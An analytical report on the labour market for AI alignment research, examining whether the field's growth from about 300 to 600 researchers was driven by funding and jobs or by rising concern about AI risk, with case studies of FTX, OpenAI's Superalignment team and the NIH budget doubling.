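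The sizes of these effects don't carry over to machine learning researchers either. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and over half of the rural Zambians qualified for the post had no paid work. Most machine learning researchers can choose between several good salaries, so raising one of them by a third may matter much less. The Ugandan result is most relevant to an unfamiliar organisation. If a new alignment nonprofit advertised a $500,000 salary, some concerned researchers might suspect that it was really a commercial company, while Anthropic's salaries would surprise few people who know the field.

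### What happens when funding disappears

Funding cuts also test commitment. If researchers continue for less money or none, the money had probably let them do work they already wanted to do. Leaving is harder to interpret, because they may have cared little about the work or may have needed the income.

Staying after a pay cut is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because people who have already moved have borne most of the switching cost. The researcher in the earlier example would need $200,000 to enter alignment if she put the risk from AI at 10%, and $50,000 of that would cover the switching cost. Once she had moved, she would stay for $150,000 even if she could return to her old job at once, and she might stay for less if her old employer had filled the post. Her salary could therefore fall by a quarter without her leaving, even if she had become no more worried about AI.

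The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed the FTX Future Fund, which started in February 2022. By September, the fund had committed more than $160 million to AI safety and other causes, such as preventing pandemics. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, though they gave no total.

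Open Philanthropy invited recipients who had lost their grants to apply to it instead, and smaller funders offered emergency grants. But Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, also paused most of its new commitments in this area for about a month while it worked out how much funding the field had lost.

The better-known organisations carried on after FTX collapsed. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and six months after the collapse it published a statement, signed by many leading AI scientists, that warned of human extinction. Both had other donors, so the fact that they carried on doesn't show that people would have worked unpaid.

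Following individuals would be a better test. Someone who resigned from a software company to spend a year on alignment, and whose grant never arrived, had to find other money, live on savings or go back. Nobody seems to have traced what these people did. A survey still could, but it would need to ask what other offers they had, since a person who returned to software after three rejected applications differs from one who never applied.

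Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped run the fund, later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lost its support more gradually. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to research how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, whose members came from an earlier alignment group and other parts of the company. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to the promised share.

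Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Those members kept their salaries, so this case shows how alignment researchers respond when a company withdraws computing power and support but not pay.

Most of the well-known members continued alignment work at a new employer. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Schulman followed in August. Collin Burns, who had led the team's research on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, also went to Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence and make it safe, so whether he stayed in the field depends on how the field is defined. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, started an investment firm.

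Several companies wanted to hire these researchers, and they could continue alignment research without losing income. The choices of those who had joined from other OpenAI teams would be better evidence, because they could return to improving the company's models on the same pay. If most of them did, computing power and a prestigious team had probably mattered more to them than the danger from AI. OpenAI published no list of where they went.

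A larger case comes from biomedicine. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then held it almost flat while prices rose. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers, expecting further increases. According to the NIH, applications for research grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006, and the share that succeeded fell from roughly 31% to 20%. The NIH was still making more awards than before the doubling, around 9,000 a year compared with 7,000, but rejections had more than doubled, from about 17,000 to 37,000.

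Few of the people the money had drawn in could have continued unpaid, because biomedical research needs a laboratory. Many spent years as postdoctoral researchers in other people's groups, and others took jobs in industry or in science-related work that involves no research. An NIH working group reported in 2012 that 26% of biomedical PhDs held tenured or tenure-track posts, down from 34% in 1993. That comparison starts five years before the NIH budget began to double, so the budget can't explain the whole decline. The decline does suggest that training had outgrown the number of permanent posts. A postdoc who gave up after several rejections may have cared about her subject as much as the professor who employed her.

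Alignment funding is growing faster than NIH funding did and depends more on one funder. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and may nearly triple in 2026. If it then held them level, the students it is paying to train would compete for a nearly fixed number of positions. They could find well-paid work elsewhere in machine learning far more easily than virologists can find it outside virology, so many would probably leave within months, including some who would gladly have stayed in alignment for half the salary.

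## Did the number of alignment researchers grow because there were more jobs?

According to the best available counts, technical AI safety research, which is wider than alignment, grew from about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. Jobs, funding and researchers' worry about AI all grew during roughly the same period, so one would expect the field to grow whether people were following the jobs or their beliefs. A cut in alignment funding would show how many researchers the money had kept in the field, but only if they had been counted beforehand.

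### Two counts, three years apart

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese listed organisations that worked on AI safety and estimated how many people at each did technical research. His total was about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs), plus 100 for non-technical work such as policy. He repeated the exercise in September 2025 and estimated about 600 technical FTEs in 67 organisations, making an intuitive guess for each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He also fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21% a year.

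McAleese's curve can't show when the field grew, because he knew only each organisation's present size and used it for every year since the organisation was founded. The curve therefore rises only when somebody founds an organisation. Google DeepMind counts as 30 FTEs from 2010, six years before it had an AGI safety team, and all 40 of Anthropic's appear in 2021, its first year. The near doubling of DeepMind's team in 2023 and 2024 doesn't appear. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, compared with about 50 on the curve. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and gave this method as the reason.

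The doubling from 300 to 600 has a different weakness, because McAleese used a longer list of organisations the second time. The organisations on his 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 researchers, a third more than he estimated at the time. Growth from 400 to 600 would be about 15% a year, compared with 26% from 300 to 600. The true rate is probably between 15% and 26%, because many of those organisations have hired since 2022, which makes 400 too high for that year.

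Both totals may also be too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18 FTEs, while McAleese's figure was 10. The researcher also said the list left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference site, cites an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at the large companies and universities.

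MATS's own figures suggest the same. It takes at least 200 scholars a year, and if 80% of them stay in AI safety and security, it supplies 160 people a year. Growth of 21% on a base of 600 is only about 126 people. Some MATS alumni go into policy or security, and some replace people who leave, but a single training programme shouldn't supply more people than the whole field gains.

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. All these figures include people outside alignment. About 100 of McAleese's 600 work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which he classes as model evaluation organisations.

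### New employers came before ChatGPT

The founding dates on McAleese's list are still useful, because an organisation can't employ anyone before it exists. The table sorts an early version of the 2025 list by founding date. Its entries add up to slightly more than 600 because it predates some of his corrections.

| Founded | Organisations | Technical FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 16 | about 130 |
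| 2021 | 9 | about 110 |
| 2022 | 14 | about 130 |
| 2023 | 10 | about 140 |
| 2024 | 15 | about 80 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | about 20 |

Twenty-three of the organisations date from 2021 and 2022, compared with three from 2019 and 2020. Nearly all of the 23 were already running or about to start when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. New places to do safety research were opening before most of the public had heard of the problem, so the increase in jobs can't simply have been a response to public alarm.

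The new jobs were probably a response to concern about AI, though, since people seldom start or fund an alignment nonprofit unless they are already worried. A fairly small number of founders and donors created jobs for a larger number of people, some of whom had no strong views and moved because of the job.

Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for about 240 of the 600 FTEs, or 40%. New organisations can recruit from older ones, so this is not the number of people whom new jobs brought into the field. For example, Josh Engels moved from DeepMind's safety team to METR, which is counted as founded in 2023.

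### Money and worry rose together

There is no reliable yearly total for spending on technical AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a summary written by a language model, gives $150 million to $400 million a year for the whole field. Spending could double without leaving that range. Coefficient Giving's figures are much more reliable, but they leave out what companies and governments spend.

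Its technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, rising by $111 million, while McAleese's counts suggest that the number of researchers was growing by 15% to 26% a year. Grants grew faster partly because organisations need time to hire and many grants last two or three years. Some of the money also bought computing or raised the pay of existing researchers. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year in pay, overheads and computing, which is a guess, the extra $111 million would pay for 185 people for two years, nearly a third of McAleese's total. If the new money mostly adds researchers, the field should grow much faster in 2026 and 2027 than it did before. Continued growth at the old rate would mean that most of the money went to existing researchers. Counting actual staff each year would show which had happened.

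FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so philanthropic funding fell just as public concern about AI began to rise. This nearly made it possible to tell whether researchers moved into alignment because of funding or because of their beliefs about AI. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government all created or enlarged safety teams in 2023. If fewer people could move into alignment early that year, the drop lasted only months, and no headcount is detailed enough to show it.

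Researchers' opinions are better documented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of a survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants, and 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean answer was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

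The latest round ran in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median had risen from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen by only two points, to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can double the median.

In the earlier choice model, a rise in belief from 5% to 10% lowers the invented researcher's reservation pay by $10,000 a year. Anthropic raised the top of its alignment salary range by $160,000 in two months of 2026. So for a typical researcher, the change in pay was much larger than the dollar value of the change in belief. But the people who switch aren't typical. McAleese's extra 300 FTEs equal about 1.5% of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey, and a group that small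 could have changed its mind completely without affecting the median answer.

Expectations about timing changed more. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, Portfolio reports. The largest change came between the 2022 survey, which ended in August, and the 2023 survey, and ChatGPT was released between the two. In Vael Gates's interviews, expected timing also seemed to matter more than agreement about the risk, so shorter timelines may have drawn more people into alignment research than higher risk estimates did. But the dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098.

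### How many researchers are worried enough?

The surveys also give a rough idea of how many researchers might move if there were positions for them. In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 25% or more. If the same were true of everyone AI Impacts invited, about 5,200 published researchers would be that worried, more than eight times McAleese's count of people working on technical safety. On that measure, the field could have grown without more researchers becoming concerned.

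A less direct question gives a much smaller number. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Three per cent of 19,874 is about 600, which is also McAleese's figure for the whole field. If researchers will move into alignment only when AI risk worries them more than anything else, nearly all such people could already have moved, and persuasion would matter a good deal. If a 25% estimate is enough, thousands of people are available and employers need only hire them.

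Both figures are uncertain. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied to the AI Impacts survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Researchers at the leading companies, who are among the people most likely to receive an alignment job offer, are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers are also from December 2024, well before the warnings that company researchers made in 2026.

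Some researchers may know too little about alignment for either explanation to apply. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. It isn't clear whether reading about alignment makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read about it.

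Age makes it harder still to separate the causes. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, researchers with no more than five years' experience saw greater risks than senior ones, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Junior researchers also have less to lose by changing subject and more to gain from a fellowship. If young researchers move into alignment more often, the reason could be their beliefs, how little they lose by switching, or the openings that suit them.

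### A growing field with a shrinking share

Machine learning has grown very quickly, and alignment might have doubled by attracting its usual share of new researchers. Only growth beyond that needs a special explanation. One reader of McAleese's post suggested that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the number of machine learning papers published each year, which had roughly doubled every two years. Longterm Wiki also gives a range of 30% to 40%.

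The comparison is rough, since many of OpenAI's employees don't do research and researchers may now write more papers each. But suppose safety research starts at 3% of the field, as in Silva's count of conference papers, and grows by 21% a year while the rest grows by 35%. After three years, safety has 77% more people, but its share has fallen to about 2.2%. A foundation could then truthfully report that it had created many jobs, even though safety research had grown more slowly than the rest of the field.

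On these numbers, there is no extra growth to explain. The new money and concern may still have had an effect, because safety's share might have fallen further without them. The same boom also created jobs for people who train larger models and raised their pay, so in the choice model the pay in a researcher's current job, *W*, rose along with the pay on offer in alignment, *P*. A researcher could have seen many more alignment jobs in 2025 than in 2022 and still had better reasons to stay where she was.

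A better measure would track individual machine learning authors to see which of them took up alignment. Nobody seems to have done this, though the data exist. One could take everyone who published at least three papers on other topics before 2022 and check whether their later papers fall into Silva's safety categories. That would separate researchers who switched from students who started in alignment. It would miss people who joined companies and stopped publishing, so it would also need employment records like those that Akcigit and colleagues used, extended beyond 2021. Someone would also need to read a sample of the papers to find researchers who had changed only their vocabulary.

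### Too few places or too few people?

If new jobs caused the growth, people should already have been waiting for them. The queues of applicants at MATS, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project suggest that they were. MATS still has a long queue even though its cohorts have grown about twentyfold.

Application counts exaggerate the supply of would-be alignment researchers, because people apply to several programmes at once. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 70 places. Every programme receives about 14 applications per place, but with 350 places in total, there are fewer than three applicants for each. If only half of them could do the work, there are about 1.4 qualified people per place. No funder seems to have matched its list of applicants with another's, which is the only way to know how much the lists overlap.

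Meanwhile, Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind and staff at Coefficient Giving have both said that a lack of people is their main limit, although Shah also warned applicants to expect strong competition. His team could have had both a shortage and strong competition if it needed experienced researchers and most applicants were beginners.

A shortage of experienced researchers also limits the number of places for beginners, who need supervisors. At DeepMind, around ten people mentored about 50 outside researchers in a year, or five each. If 60 people in the field could each supervise five newcomers a year, there would be 300 places, and doubling the stipends would not add any. The shortage of experienced researchers would then explain both the long queue of beginners and the unfilled senior posts.

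Foundations may be able to relieve this by paying senior researchers to move from other parts of machine learning. Someone who has run a language-model group for ten years already knows how to supervise students, even if alignment is new to her, and in this example each person who switched would open five places. Myers's results suggest that established scientists want a great deal of money to change direction, but the cost per researcher looks lower if one also counts the students she would train. She would first need some time to learn the subject, and if she moved only for the money, she might teach five students to do her old research and call it alignment.

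Pay is another clue, because employers who can't find enough people raise their offers. The raises at Anthropic, and those Coefficient Giving has urged its grantees to make, suggest a shortage of strong candidates. But Anthropic also raised pay outside alignment, so it may have been responding to competition for machine learning staff in general. The UK AI Security Institute kept its pay ranges unchanged from early 2026 to September, perhaps because it had enough applicants or wasn't free to offer more.

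The answer seems to depend on experience. There were probably too few places for students and recent graduates, so almost every new fellowship with a mentor added someone to the field. Few candidates were able to lead a project, so employers often filled new posts at that level with people from other alignment employers. A researcher with six years in computer vision is in neither group, since she can run experiments but has no record in alignment. This report is about researchers like her, but most employers haven't published how many of them apply or the reasons for rejecting them.

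### Why the moves don't divide into shares

Even perfect records would not support a statement such as "60% of the growth came from jobs". The example below uses invented figures for how many of 100 machine learning researchers working on other topics would move into alignment in each of four situations.

| | Few openings | Many openings |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs unchanged | 2 | 5 |
| Beliefs changed | 4 | 20 |

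Without new openings or a change in beliefs, two researchers move. With both, 20 do, an increase of 18. If the openings come first, they raise the number from two to five, which accounts for three of the extra moves, and the change in beliefs accounts for the other 15. If beliefs change first, that raises the number from two to four, and the openings then raise it to 20, which accounts for 16 of the extra moves. Openings therefore explain either a sixth of the increase or almost nine-tenths of it, depending on which change comes first.

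This happens because 13 of the 18 researchers need both. Someone who becomes worried about AI but has nowhere to work on it does not move, and neither does someone who sees an advertisement for a job they consider pointless. In a different group, openings alone might move eight people, beliefs alone 12, and both together 20. Openings would then account for eight moves in either order, and it would make sense to say what share of the moves they caused. The accounts of people who moved, Scott Aaronson's above all, suggest that the effect of each change often depends on the other.

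Economists sometimes average over the possible orders of the two changes, a method called the Shapley value. Here it gives openings 9.5 moves and beliefs 8.5, but these averages don't help anyone decide what to do. A funder who created the openings in 2021, when few researchers were worried, would have gained three people. The same funder today gains 16. Without the change in beliefs, 15 of today's 18 moves would disappear, which is the relevant number for someone considering whether public warnings still matter. Sixteen and 15 add up to more than 18 because the people who need both changes are counted twice.

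We have observed only two of the four situations, the one before jobs and beliefs changed and the one after both had. The other two have to be estimated from places where jobs increased but beliefs did not change, or the reverse. One imperfect way to do this would be to compare equally worried researchers at employers with and without an alignment team.

### Following the applicants on either side of the line

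A funder could get better evidence from records it already holds. Suppose it ranks proposals by score and funds as many as its budget allows. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff will have nearly the same scores, so they are probably similar in ability and in their interest in alignment. The size of the budget determines which of them get money. If the funder traced both groups three and five years later, any clear difference in what they worked on would be an effect of the money. Myers's comparison of successful and unsuccessful NIH applicants uses a similar idea.

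The people running the study would need to decide in advance what counts as working on alignment, and record each applicant's topics before the award. Publications would show what most academics work on. For people who joined companies, they would also need job titles and perhaps a short questionnaire, so that they don't mistake a researcher who stopped publishing for one who left the field. They would also need to check that applicants just above and below the award cutoff had similar records before the award, because the comparison would fail if programme staff had moved favourites above the cutoff.

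Many unsuccessful applicants will find money elsewhere, so comparing them with the winners understates the effect of funding. Suppose 40% of those below the funding cutoff get another alignment grant, and three years later 42% of the winners work on alignment, compared with 30% of the others. The gap is 12 percentage points, but the share who received funding differs by only 60 points, so the effect of being funded at all is 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. The unadjusted 12 points are what this particular funder added.

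The main difficulty is the small number of applicants near the funding cutoff. The Alignment Project's first round made just over 60 awards, so perhaps 30 winners would be close to it. With 30 people on each side, a gap of 25 percentage points could arise by chance. Detecting a gap of 15 points reliably would take about 160 people on each side, so several funders would have to pool their records and agree on a definition of alignment. MATS could reach that number alone because its cohorts are large and frequent, but most of its applicants are at an early stage, so its results would apply more to people entering research than to researchers switching fields. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would be harder to use, because staff judged proposals as they arrived and there may have been no fixed cutoff.

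A study of applicants near the funding threshold would suit a funder deciding whether to expand, because those are the people a larger budget would reach. It would not show what would have happened to the strongest applicants, who could probably have found money elsewhere, or to people who never applied.

The funder could also study beliefs by asking every applicant a few questions about AI risk before the decision and keeping the answers from reviewers. It could then see whether the award changed the research direction of worried and unworried applicants equally. That would supply some of the missing comparisons in the 100-researcher example, at least for people willing to apply. Testing the effect of beliefs themselves would need an experiment. Field randomly assigned participants one of four passages to read, including a warning by the AI scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that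 avoided the subject of catastrophe, and asked for their opinions before and afterwards. A larger version could track what participants later worked on, which matters more here than whether they agreed with the passage.

The UK AI Security Institute is in a good position to do a three-year follow-up. The Alignment Project had announced its first awards by February 2026, so the follow-up could begin in 2029 if the institute keeps the scores of the more than 700 proposals it rejected.
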